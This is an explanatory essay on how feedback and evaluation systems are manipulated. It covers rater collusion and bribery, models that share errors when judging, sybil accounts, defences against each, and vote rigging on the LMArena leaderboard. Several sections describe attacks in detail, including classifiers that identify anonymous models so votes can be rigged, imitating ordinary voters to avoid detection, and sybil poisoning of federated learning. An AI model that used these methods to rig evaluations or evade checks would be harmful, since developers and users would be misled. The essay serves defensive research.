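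The company has to check more items if it pays for peer agreement on the unchecked ones instead of a flat fee. Raters who all follow length earn 0.50 on each unchecked item, while honest raters earn 0.18. The company has to check 68 per cent of items before honesty is better for the group, and 75 per cent before a single rater would stop following length while the others continue.

Higher pay makes the difference larger. At $5 a point, the company has to check only 7 per cent of items if it pays flat fees. With peer payments it still has to check 55 per cent, because a higher rate increases the reward for rating by length as well as the reward for reading.

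Gao and colleagues prove in general that if raters would all prefer reporting the cue when there are no checks and reading takes no effort, adding peer payments never reduces the checks needed to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. They show that this condition holds for many published rules under natural assumptions about the cue. They also report that their own flat-fee system worked well for grading a large class over three years.

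The comparison sets a demanding standard for peer payments, though. If raters never find a shared cue, peer payments can make honesty an equilibrium without any checks, whereas the flat-fee scheme always needs some. Gao and colleagues also count the cost of checks but not of rewards, because they have in mind rewards such as grades or points. A labelling company pays its raters in money, so it might prefer more checks to larger bonuses.

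Trusted labels can also cover more raters if the raters check each other in layers. Luca de Alfaro and colleagues (2015) proposed a tree in which experts check the top layer of students, whose grades are used to check the layer below, and so on. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the incentives at the top are strong enough. But each student has to know which layer she is in, and the guarantee for each layer depends on the layer above grading honestly.

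If the company can guess the cue, it may not need trusted labels. For example, if it suspects that raters follow length, it can group the items by whether the longer answer comes first or second, and compare different items only within each group. Raters who follow length then match on every shared item and every different one, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest raters still earn 0.18.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to raters who copy from a chatbot. The chatbot's answers are a low-effort cue that raters can agree on, because two people who ask the same chatbot get similar answers. The company has a model label the items, then applies the Correlated Agreement rule within each group of items that the model gave the same label.

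Two raters may still share chatbot errors that the company's model does not make. To deter every kind of cheating, the company's labels have to account for nearly all the correlation between the raters' chatbots. Zhang and colleagues find that the labels don't do this, even when everyone uses the same model. To deter only raters who read some items and copy or guess the rest, it is enough that careful people agree with each other more strongly than chatbots agree with people or with other chatbots, after the company has accounted for its own model's labels. This weaker condition generally held on the subjective tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested, as long as the company used the same model as the cheaters.

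They then replaced some of the real labellers in each dataset with simulated cheaters. On 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, the adjusted rule scored a genuine labeller above a cheater 85 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary Correlated Agreement. In the worst tenth of trials, the adjusted rule did so at most 77 per cent of the time and the ordinary rule at most 43 per cent, which is worse than chance. On toxicity labels, the average gain was only two percentage points.

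In these trials the simulated cheaters and the company both used GPT-4, so the company had guessed the cue correctly. The cheaters also never tried to avoid detection. The method may work less well against a better chatbot, because it relies on people having something in common that the chatbot lacks.

### A bribe that costs nothing

Raters may not need to find their own cue if an outsider names one and pays them to follow it. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe that can cost the briber nothing if it works. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, credits the idea to Andrew Miller. The attack targets systems in which people vote on a fact and earn a reward P for voting with the majority.

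Suppose 99 raters vote on whether a reply is safe, and each earns $1 if she sides with the majority. The reply is unsafe, but an outsider wants the verdict to be "safe". He promises $1.01 to everyone who votes "safe" if "unsafe" wins, and nothing if "safe" wins. Each rater then faces these payments:

| | She votes "unsafe" | She votes "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "unsafe" | $1.00 | $1.01 |
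| Most others vote "safe" | $0 | $1.00 |

A rater earns more by voting "safe", whatever the others do. If the raters care only about money and trust the promise, they all vote "safe", and the company pays them $1 each. The briber pays nothing, because he promised money only to raters on the losing side.

The bribe works because it insures raters against failure. Without it, a rater who expects the others to be honest would lose $1 by voting "safe". The briber covers that loss and adds a cent, so the rater has no reason to care whether the plan succeeds. The most the briber can owe is $49.49, if 49 raters accept and 50 refuse.

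*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes "guided" bribes, which the briber pays to anyone who follows instructions, from "effective" bribes, which he pays only if the attack succeeds. A guided bribe of $1.01 to each of 99 raters would cost $99.99. With an effective bribe, the raters bear the risk of failure, so a rater who expects the others to stay honest will refuse it.

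A bribe works only if raters believe the briber's promise. Buterin suggests that a briber could make the promise credible through his reputation, a trusted intermediary or a contract that a blockchain enforces automatically. Soóki-Tóth et al. (2025) study bribery contracts that require no trust in the briber, because cryptographic proof of the requested behaviour can release the payment. Some blockchain systems, where large token holders may also collude, make votes public, so such proof is easier to get there than in a labelling firm that keeps individual answers private. A briber who cannot verify the votes would have to pay anyone who claimed to have obeyed.

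The best defence Buterin discusses, which he credits to Paul Sztorc, is to make raters put down a deposit and to take more of the losing side's deposits the closer the vote is. If each rater deposits $100 and a near tie costs the minority all of it, the briber has to promise more than $101 each, or about $4,950 for 49 raters. The attack still costs nothing if it succeeds, but far fewer people could credibly promise that much. Annotators who earn cents per item are unlikely to put down $100.

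Raters could instead try to cheat the briber by splitting their votes. If 50 vote "unsafe" and 49 vote "safe", the truth wins and the group collects $99.49, slightly more than the $99 it would earn if everyone were honest. But when the others split roughly evenly, each rater still does better by voting "safe", so enough of them switch that "safe" wins and the briber pays nothing.

Another suggestion is to let each round of voters decide who deserved payment in the previous round, so that a briber has to corrupt every future round as well. Buterin objects that if voters expect the briber to corrupt even one later round, they have reason to cooperate with the briber in all the rounds before it.

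He also observes that Bitcoin's system for agreeing on transactions is open to a similar bribe, yet has survived. Honesty may partly explain this, since a briber cannot be sure of success if enough people refuse on principle. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the plain voting game may have some resistance to bribery. For example, a rival with an interest in the truth might make a counter-offer to honest voters, so that neither vote would be best in every case.

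The same insurance works against a rule that pays for agreement on the same item minus agreement on different items. An outsider could ask raters always to prefer the answer that flatters his product. If that answer comes first half the time, raters who all obey earn 0.50 points from the company, the same as if they all judged by length. At 56 cents a point, a lone rater who obeys among honest peers loses 10 cents of pay but saves effort worth 10 cents, so a promise of one cent is enough to persuade her.

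### Models that make the same mistakes

When the raters are language models, they can have the same effect as a colluding group without any agreement or incentive. They may have been trained on similar text and in similar ways, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The developer sees several raters agree on a wrong label and concludes that it is probably right.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, they compared every pair among 71 models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more than 33 per cent of the time. But more accurate models shared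 more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company had made each model.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

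Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites other research that puts the typical range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

Statisticians convert such correlations into an effective number of independent raters. If n raters have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

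n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent raters nine models from seven families are worth. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people was taken as the right answer. The models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth only 2.2 independent raters. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6.

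All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. Kohli estimates that item difficulty explains only 7 to 14 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. However, Kohli counts an answer as an error when it differs from the human majority, and people often disagree about these sentences, so some errors may reflect a shared interpretation rather than a mistake.

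In a later study of stronger models, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent raters. A majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, but would have been right about 98 per cent of the time if the errors had been independent. On 300 pairs about safety, the vote was right 68 per cent of the time, below the models' individual average of 71 per cent.

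With 400 pairs and 92 per cent accuracy, each model made only about 30 errors, so the 0.56 estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68, and even the lower end implies a lot of shared error. Using different companies' models did not help much. Across the six frontier models in the study, models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models.

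Shared errors also distort peer prediction payments. Take two raters with 0.8 accuracy and equally common labels. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, and each is equally likely to err on either label, the payment for agreement on the same item minus agreement on different items is

0.18 + 0.32ρ.

A correlation of 0.56 between the two raters' errors doubles the payment to 0.36, although the labels are no more accurate. If the raters make exactly the same errors, they earn 0.50, as much as the two people who picked the longer answer.

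A model that was always right would earn only 0.30 when paired with one of these raters, because it would disagree with each of the rater's errors. A developer who chose models by this score would prefer a copy of the rater to a model that made no errors. Kim and colleagues found a related bias when one model grades others against its own answers. The grading model overstates the accuracy of weaker models that share its errors and understates the accuracy of stronger models that avoid them.

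However, Qiu and colleagues found one respect in which peer prediction does more than reward similarity. They tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of three models from different families. Weaker experts still tended to separate the two groups better than stronger ones. Their method compares long written answers, which give an expert more information than a single label. They leave guarantees against collusion to future work.

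Penalties and secrecy may break up a group of human colluders, but they don't affect models that share a blind spot. Better ways of combining the votes haven't helped much either. Even with access to the right answers, the established methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

Choosing more varied models is useful if they don't add too many extra errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the effective number of raters rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. The three models from GPT, Claude and Grok still did better on their own, at 93.3 per cent.

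Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate each model is and which mistakes the models share. The developer can use those examples to judge how much to trust agreement between the models, but they may not lead to a better voting rule. When the researchers used trusted examples to choose a rule for eight other datasets, the result was a plain majority vote every time.

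### Documented rings

The clearest documented cases of human collusion come from academic reviewing. In a 2021 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Michael Littman described rings of authors who submit papers to the same conference and tell each other the titles, although reviewing is supposed to be anonymous. They hide their connections, ask to review each other's papers and then recommend them. The members explicitly agree to do this, and they want to influence the outcome rather than be paid for reviews. A conference paper usually has only a few reviewers, so two friendly ones can make a large difference. The article shows that such rings exist, but not how common they are.

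There is much less direct evidence of collusion among paid annotators. The Halloween experiment shows that Mechanical Turk workers can converge on an uninformative strategy when it pays, but the researchers designed the game to test that. Checco, Bates and Demartini's 2018 attack on golden questions relies on workers pooling what they have seen, but it was a demonstration, not a case of workers caught colluding. The press reports about Scale AI describe spam, copied answers and people who returned after the firm removed them. They do not describe annotators agreeing on false labels.

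This doesn't show that such rings are rare, because labelling firms have little reason to publicise them and a successful ring would be hard to spot from the labels. Its members would agree with each other unusually often, which many quality checks treat as a sign of good work.

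## One person, many accounts: sybil attacks

In a sybil attack, one person poses as several independent participants. Unlike colluding raters, she doesn't have to trust anyone else or share the gain.

In the collusion example, the rater who wanted a caution level of 0.8 had to pay another rater to help her raise the median of three reports. If she instead opens two more accounts and reports 0.8 from all three, the median becomes 0.8 and she pays nobody. Peer payments have the same weakness. If a company pairs two accounts that belong to the same rater, she can make their answers match by always picking the longer reply, without relying on a stranger to do the same.

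A person can also use her identities one after another, like the spammers who returned to Scale AI after the firm removed them. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) treats such fresh starts as a separate threat from sybils, because they let a person escape a bad record but give her no extra votes.

### Strategyproof rules and extra reports

A strategyproof rule protects against false reports, but not against a rater who submits extra reports from other accounts. Suppose nine raters want caution levels of 1 to 9, one rater at each level. The median is 5, and the rater who wants 9 cannot raise it by changing her report. If she adds four accounts that each report 10, there are thirteen reports and the median is 7. With eight such accounts, she controls nine of the seventeen reports and the median is 9.

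Discarding extreme reports would not help. Four extra reports of 7 also move the median to 7, and 7 is an ordinary opinion in this group.

A rule is false-name-proof if no one gains by taking part under several identities. The median is strategyproof but not false-name-proof, because strategyproofness only rules out gains from misreporting when the number of reports is fixed.

In 2011, Taiki Todo, Atsushi Iwasaki and Makoto Yokoo described some rules that do withstand extra accounts when reports lie on a line. The developer picks a default level in advance, adds one fewer copy of it than there are reports, and takes the median of the reports and copies together. With a default of 0, the nine raters' reports and eight zeros give a median of 1. If the rater at 9 adds four accounts, the developer adds four more zeros and the median stays at 1.

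This resistance has a serious drawback, because one rater who likes the default can block all the others. The level leaves the default only if every rater wants to move it in the same direction, and then it moves only as far as the rater who wants the smallest change.

The position is worse when raters may rank the options in any order. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, considered rules that may use randomness, ignore voters' names and treat all options alike. He calls such a rule anonymity-proof if no voter ever gains by casting extra votes, whether or not they match her first one, and no voter ever gains by staying away. He showed that every rule meeting these conditions works as follows:

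1. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random.
2. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If anyone disagrees, a coin toss decides between the two.

Suppose 100 raters rank answers A, B and C. All of them put A first, but they disagree about the order of B and C. Even if the fixed probability is zero, A wins only two times in three, because one draw in three is between B and C. If a single rater then moves A to last place, every draw ends in a coin toss and each answer wins a third of the time. The rule treats a vote of 99 to 1 the same as a vote of 50 to 50 because someone with many accounts can inflate the number of votes, so it can safely use only whether anybody disagrees.

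### Checking identities without an authority

If voting rules cannot keep extra accounts from swaying the result, the platform has to stop people from opening them. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed how hard that is when no trusted authority vouches for identities. He considers participants in a computer network who start as strangers and know one another only through messages. Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers herself or rely on the word of participants she has already accepted.

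A test has to demand something that one participant could not do twice, such as solving a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for an hour. Douceur proves that such tests have two weaknesses. An attacker with twenty times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as twenty participants. And if newcomers do not all take the test at the same moment, even a slow attacker can pass it again and again, registering under a new name each time, without limit. The second weakness also applies to the puzzles that websites use to screen out automated sign-ups.

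Vouching adds two more weaknesses. If a newcomer needs three existing members to vouch for her, three dishonest members can admit as many invented people as they like. Even a single attacker with ordinary resources can exploit tests that are run at different times. If 90 honest members test newcomers in groups of three, one group after another, she can pass each group's test under a different identity and end up with thirty identities, each with three honest vouchers.

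Excluding sybils therefore requires that participants have nearly equal resources, that everyone runs tests at the same time across the whole system, and that more participants vouch for each newcomer than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large systems. His model also assumes that every message arrives, which makes defense easier.

Many systems that seem to work without an authority rely on one indirectly. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers by their internet addresses, and so depended on whoever allocates the addresses. A website that asks for a phone number depends on phone companies in the same way. If those companies change how they work for unrelated reasons, the website can lose its protection against sybil accounts without anyone there noticing.

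*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it covered either recommended trusted certification, following Douceur, or stated the problem without solving it. It also points out that Douceur gives the certifying authority no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate.

### Reputation computed from endorsements

A platform could instead tolerate fake accounts and try to give them no weight, for example by scoring each account on who endorses it. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved a limit on this approach for symmetric scoring rules. Traupman explains that relabelling the accounts under such a rule leaves their reputations unchanged, so only the pattern of endorsements counts. As Loiseau (2016) states the result in *Network Economics*, no symmetric rule can prevent a person from using sybils to catch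 up with someone who used to rank above her.

A rater can raise her score under a symmetric rule by copying the whole network. Suppose five raters endorse one another in a pattern that puts Ann at the top and Dan near the bottom. Dan opens five accounts and has them endorse one another in the same pattern. One of them occupies the same place in the fake half of the network that Ann occupies in the real half, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score. Copying the network helps Dan if accounts and endorsements between them are free and the rule does not give everyone equal scores.

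The solution is to measure trust starting from an account that the platform already trusts. Fake accounts can endorse one another, but no trust reaches them unless a real account endorses one of them. One such rule, maximum flow, limits how much trust each endorsement can carry and scores an account by how much trust can flow to it from the starting account. If at most 5 units can reach Dan, no account that receives trust only through him can score more than 5.

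Dan can still profit by adding accounts. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that maximum flow meets Cheng and Friedman's standard, which concerns the score of each single account, but fails when the standard is applied to the combined score of all the accounts Dan controls. If he puts 100 accounts behind his own and the rule scores each separately, each can score 5, for a total of 500.

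In 2011, Sven Seuken and David Parkes argued that rules with a trusted starting point also cannot prevent sybil attacks if accounts with no links don't affect anyone's score, scores don't depend on account names, and the rule rewards every contribution that connects back to the starting point. They concluded that an attacker could then obtain work from others without doing any. Stannat and colleagues found that the proof counts as zero some real work the attacker has already done for an honest participant. Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction. Their conclusion fails under the new definitions, but it holds if the rule also satisfies certain stronger conditions on how it responds to reports.

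### Making identities costly or unique

Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) dropped this assumption in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*.

Suppose two answers compete, each rater would gain at most $100 if her favourite won, and an extra account costs $1. The developer can let each additional vote raise an answer's chance of winning by one percentage point, starting from an even chance. An extra account then adds at most $1 to a rater's expected gain, so nobody profits by opening one. A 60–40 vote gives the leader a 70 per cent chance, and a lead of 50 votes makes the win certain. In a large crowd, even a narrow percentage lead exceeds 50 votes, so the majority's favourite almost always wins.

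The rule fails against anyone with more at stake. If the company that made one of the answers would gain $10,000 from a win, each extra vote is worth $100 to it and costs $1. Raters who collude can also break the rule, because ten of them splitting the price of an account each pay 10 cents to gain up to $1.

Honest people also have to pay the fee. Traupman notes that an entry cost has to stay low enough not to discourage legitimate users, but a sum that is trivial for a company may be a day's pay for an annotator. Douceur's problem of unequal resources therefore applies to money as well as computing power. An account usually lasts for many votes, so the fee has to exceed what a sybil can earn from all of them.

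Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out in 2024, are meant to limit people to one account each without charging them. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who does not already hold a credential, then gives her a digital one. She can use it to prove to a website that she is a distinct person without revealing who she is. The website can detect if she tries to register twice, but two websites cannot track her by combining their records.

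This defence then depends on the issuer of the credentials. A careless or corrupt issuer can give them to people who do not exist, and one person may collect a credential from each of several issuers. People can also sell or lend their credentials. An attacker who buys them has to find and pay real people, which makes the attack more like hired collusion, but he may not need to trust them much if they hand over control of their accounts.

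By 2026, much of the technical basis was in place. The World Wide Web Consortium had published its first standard for such credentials in 2019 and one for the matching identifiers in 2022. A 2024 European Union law required member states to offer their citizens digital identity wallets, which could hold such credentials, by the end of 2026. The best-known attempt to check uniqueness directly is World, which scans people's irises. Privacy regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting scans in 2024.

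Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested a simpler version in which hospitals, not individuals, hold the credentials. A licensing board or similar body approves each hospital, and a program on a blockchain accepts contributions to a shared model only from approved hospitals. The program rejected all 15,785 contributions that simulated sybils submitted during training. Hospitals are an easy case because public authorities already license them and they don't need anonymity. Tertulino and colleagues also released code that would let a member prove its membership without revealing its identity, which matters most for individuals, but they did not evaluate it.

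### Trust graphs

A social network can look for sybils in the pattern of friendships. An attacker can create a thousand accounts and link them to one another freely, but can link them to a real user only if that user accepts. If few real users accept, the fake accounts form a cluster with few connections to everyone else. Detection programs look for such clusters, for example by following random chains of friendships from known real users and checking which accounts the chains rarely reach.

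The same bottleneck can limit votes. If a platform passes votes along friendships to a trusted counter, and each friendship can carry only one vote, an attacker with a thousand accounts but only three friendships with real users gets at most three votes. Scoring each account separately does not limit the attacker's total this way.

Both methods fail when real users befriend strangers. In *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) argue that most detection methods assume few links between fake and real accounts, but that many real networks don't fit this assumption. They add that researchers usually test the methods on artificial networks built to fit it. If one user in five accepts every request, 500 requests produce about 100 links, and the fake cluster is no longer separate from the real accounts.

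One proposal is for a platform to identify careless users by sending test requests from a dummy account to a limited number of people. Links to the accounts of people who accept should count for less. If a user known to be real rejects requests from sybils, that is good evidence that her connections are real. Adding this step before three existing detection methods improved their accuracy. The tests used friendships from real social networks but simulated the attacks, and each simulated user either accepted every fake request or refused them all.

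A trust graph also needs existing relationships between its members. Paid annotators who have never met have none, and asking them to vouch for each other would mostly lead them to buy and sell endorsements.

### Influence earned through accuracy

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed the influence limiter in 2007 for recommender systems, in which ratings of an item arrive one at a time and the system later learns whether the item was good. Anyone can open accounts, but a new account starts with almost no influence and has to earn more by rating items accurately.

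Let p be the system's prediction before an account rates the item, and let q be the prediction it would make if it took the new rating fully into account. If the account's reputation is R, the system moves only part of the way:

new prediction = p + min(1, R) · (q − p)

Once the truth is known, the system updates the reputation:

new R = R + min(1, R) · (squared error of p − squared error of q)

Suppose a new account has a reputation of 0.001 and pushes the prediction for a bad item from 0.5 towards 1. The prediction moves only to 0.5005. When the item turns out to be bad, the account's reputation falls to 0.00025, so its next push will have a quarter of the effect. An account that copies earlier ratings gains no reputation, because the prediction already includes them.

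An account's net damage can never exceed its starting reputation. Whenever it makes a prediction worse, it loses at least as much reputation as it adds in squared error, and its reputation cannot fall below zero. However they coordinate, a thousand accounts that each start at 0.001 can therefore add at most 1 to the total squared error, as much as a single completely wrong prediction.

A low starting reputation also limits the influence of honest newcomers. Suppose a rater's information would reduce the squared error by 0.1 on each item. Her reputation then grows by 10 per cent per item, so she needs about 73 items to reach full influence, and until then the system discards much of her information. Cutting the starting reputation to 0.0001 keeps the same limit on damage against 10,000 accounts, but she then needs another 24 items to reach full influence.

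In 2008, Resnick and Sami proved that any system that limits the damage from n sybils to c must discard useful information from each genuine rater, in an amount that grows at least in proportion to log(n/c). Because the growth is logarithmic, protecting against ten times as many accounts means discarding only a fixed extra amount, which makes this one of the less wasteful defences.

However, the limit applies only to net damage. As with Hao and Duan's weighting scheme, a patient attacker can build up influence honestly and then use it to ruin one prediction that matters to her. Her earlier contributions offset the harm in the total, but they may not make up for it to the people who relied on that prediction. Both methods also need the truth to emerge later, so they offer little help with questions of taste.

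*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) addresses part of that problem with a protocol for people who repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious user. This guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even when the groups have incompatible tastes, so no majority has to define what counts as accurate.

### Discounting participants who behave alike

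A platform that doesn't know who its participants are can still compare what they send. One person's accounts tend to pursue the same aim, so their contributions may look suspiciously alike. Clement Fung, Chris Yoon and Ivan Beschastnikh built a defence called FoolsGold on this idea in 2020. It applies to federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and send only model updates. FoolsGold compares participants' past updates and gives very little weight to participants whose histories closely resemble each other.

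Tertulino and colleagues compared FoolsGold with other defences on real health records. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which jointly trained a small model to predict which patients died in hospital. From the tenth of 50 training rounds, they added 2, 5, 10 or 15 sybils, making up as much as 60 per cent of all participants. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the model scored between 0.87 and 0.90 without an attack.

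In the first attack, all the sybils sent the same random update. When they made up a third of the participants, plain averaging fell to 0.57, while the median, which takes the middle value of each model parameter, stayed at 0.89. The median fell to 0.50 once half the participants were sybils. FoolsGold gave the sybils no weight from the first round of the attack and stayed at 0.89 even when they were 60 per cent of the participants.

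The second attack added different random noise to each sybil's update. The sybils' updates then resembled one another less than the honest hospitals' updates did, because hospitals with similar patients produce similar updates. FoolsGold therefore took weight away from the hospitals. Sybils made up a third of the participants and started with about a third of the weight, but within 16 rounds they held all of it, and AUC fell to 0.46.

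In a third attack, the sybils trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, so that their updates looked like those of ordinary hospitals:

| Defence | How it combines the updates | AUC with one-third sybils | AUC with half sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | weights each by the size of its dataset | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Norm clipping | shrinks unusually large updates, then averages | 0.74 | 0.20 |
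| Median | takes the middle value of each parameter | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | drops the highest and lowest values, then averages | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum | picks the update closest to its neighbours | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | discounts participants with similar histories | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Credentials | averages updates from approved hospitals only | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum were generally reliable only while sybils were a minority, as their theory predicts. One exception was that Krum still reached 0.90 when half the participants were noisy sybils, because the sybils' updates lay too far apart for any to be close to its neighbours. But an attacker who knows which defence a system uses can choose an attack that defeats it, because none of the defences based on the updates alone withstood all three attacks.

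Similarity between raters is just as ambiguous. Careful raters often agree, whereas accounts that answer yes-or-no items at random, except for the few their owner cares about, agree only slightly more than half the time. A company that gave less weight to raters who agree would penalise the careful ones first, while peer prediction would pay them for agreeing.

Another approach checks each update against trusted data, as golden questions do for labels. Tertulino and colleagues cite FLTrust, a 2021 method that can withstand a dishonest majority by having the organiser score updates against a small clean dataset. This is awkward for hospitals because the organiser would have to hold representative patient records, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

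Credentials kept the sybils out whatever they sent, but did not protect against an approved hospital that cheated. When the largest hospital reversed its own outcomes, mean AUC under plain averaging fell to 0.75 across three runs, one of which scored 0.48. When the two largest hospitals did so, mean AUC fell to 0.41. Taking the median of the approved hospitals' updates kept AUC at 0.89 in both cases, because one or two cheats among ten are a minority and credentials stop them from adding sybil accounts.

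Tertulino and colleagues recommend that combination, but their evidence for it is limited. All ten hospitals were subsets of one hospital system's records, most conditions were run only three to five times, and no more than two approved hospitals cheated at once. If enough of them had conspired to form a majority, the median would have failed as it did against sybils.

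## How few false votes change a leaderboard or a model

Twenty false votes for B erase A's 60–40 lead when only 100 raters have compared the two. Real leaderboards and training sets contain far more votes, spread over many models and questions. Researchers have measured how many false votes it takes to change them, but mostly on offline copies and small models, because testing a live system would corrupt it.

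### Votes on a leaderboard

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, hides the names of the two models until a visitor has voted. Someone who wants to promote one model therefore has to recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple statistical classifiers to do this, using answers from 22 models. On the kinds of question that worked best, the classifiers identified most models with over 95 per cent accuracy. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, because half the test answers came from the target model.

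They then added false votes to an offline copy of the leaderboard with 129 models. The simulated attacker voted only when he thought he had recognised his target model, which appears in about one in 65 battles (comparisons of two models).

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Battles the attacker has to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to second | 903 | 60,000 |
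| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Last (129th) to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but this holds for only six of the eight one-place moves they report among the top five models. Pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125 votes.

The simulation also assumed that the attacker is wrong 5 per cent of the time. In 6,500 battles, the target appears about 100 times and the attacker recognises it about 95 times. If the same error rate applies to the other 6,400 battles, he also mistakes another model for the target about 320 times. The vote counts in the table roughly equal the target's expected appearances, so they seem to leave out these mistaken votes. The mistaken votes help many different models and their effects largely cancel out, but they give the site more false votes to detect.

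False votes change a new model's score more because the model has fewer honest votes. LMArena used to list models that companies had tested before release once they reached 2,000 battles. If a model had won half of its 2,000 battles, 200 false wins would raise its score by about 32 points on the Elo scale used in chess, assuming its opponents' scores stayed the same. The third-placed model in the simulation had 77,509 votes, and 200 false wins would raise the score of a model with that many by less than a point.

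### Using every battle

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also improve his model's ranking by voting in battles where it does not appear. The site fits all the Bradley–Terry scores together, so each vote affects every score. Suppose a rival's score depends on its battles with model C, of which it won 60 per cent, putting it 0.41 above C. If C then loses many battles to other models, C's score falls and pulls the rival's down too, even though the rival has lost no more battles.

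Min and colleagues tested the effect of false votes on a record of about 1.7 million past votes. With 20,000 new votes and perfect knowledge of which models were answering, an attacker who used every battle to promote his model raised it by about ten places on average. One who voted only for his own model gained about four. In one set of tests, the attacker who used every battle still gained five or six places when his model appeared in none of the new ones. Adding 100,000 votes from other users hardly reduced the gain.

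The paper claims that "hundreds" of votes can improve a model's ranking, but its main tables use 20,000. A gain of ten places from 20,000 votes is an average of 2,000 votes per place. A few hundred may be enough where neighbouring models have almost equal scores, but that is a much narrower claim than the paper's.

The two studies also count differently. Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker enters, while Huang and colleagues' figure of about a thousand votes leaves out the tens of thousands of battles in which the attacker abstains. On Min and colleagues' measure, the count for moving from second to first in the earlier simulation is 45,000 instead of 696.

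In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to identify the models himself. He gained an average of five places if he had the past votes and three if he had only the public scores. The classifiers identified the model behind 328 of 360 answers from the real site, although these answers came from only three models.

### Defences and their effect

Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and checks for malicious users. It also discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name. By the time the paper appeared, the developers were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to screen out automated visitors. Logins make extra accounts more expensive, but they have the weaknesses of any identity check.

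Huang and colleagues estimate that attacking a site without defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. If the site ignored repeated questions, the attacker would need a new classifier for each question, which they estimate would add $2.20 to the cost of each action. Moving a model from second to first would then cost about $99,000. But Min and colleagues' classifiers also worked on questions that were not in their training data, so an attacker might avoid most of this expense.

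Checking voters' behaviour works best against careless attackers. Huang and colleagues' statistical test, which looks for people whose votes differ from the usual pattern, caught attackers who voted randomly in battles without their target model, but not those who followed the public ranking. Adding noise to the published scores exposed the second group but made the leaderboard less accurate. In Min and colleagues' tests, an attacker who partly imitated ordinary voters cut the detection rate to 20 per cent and lost less than 15 per cent of his gain.

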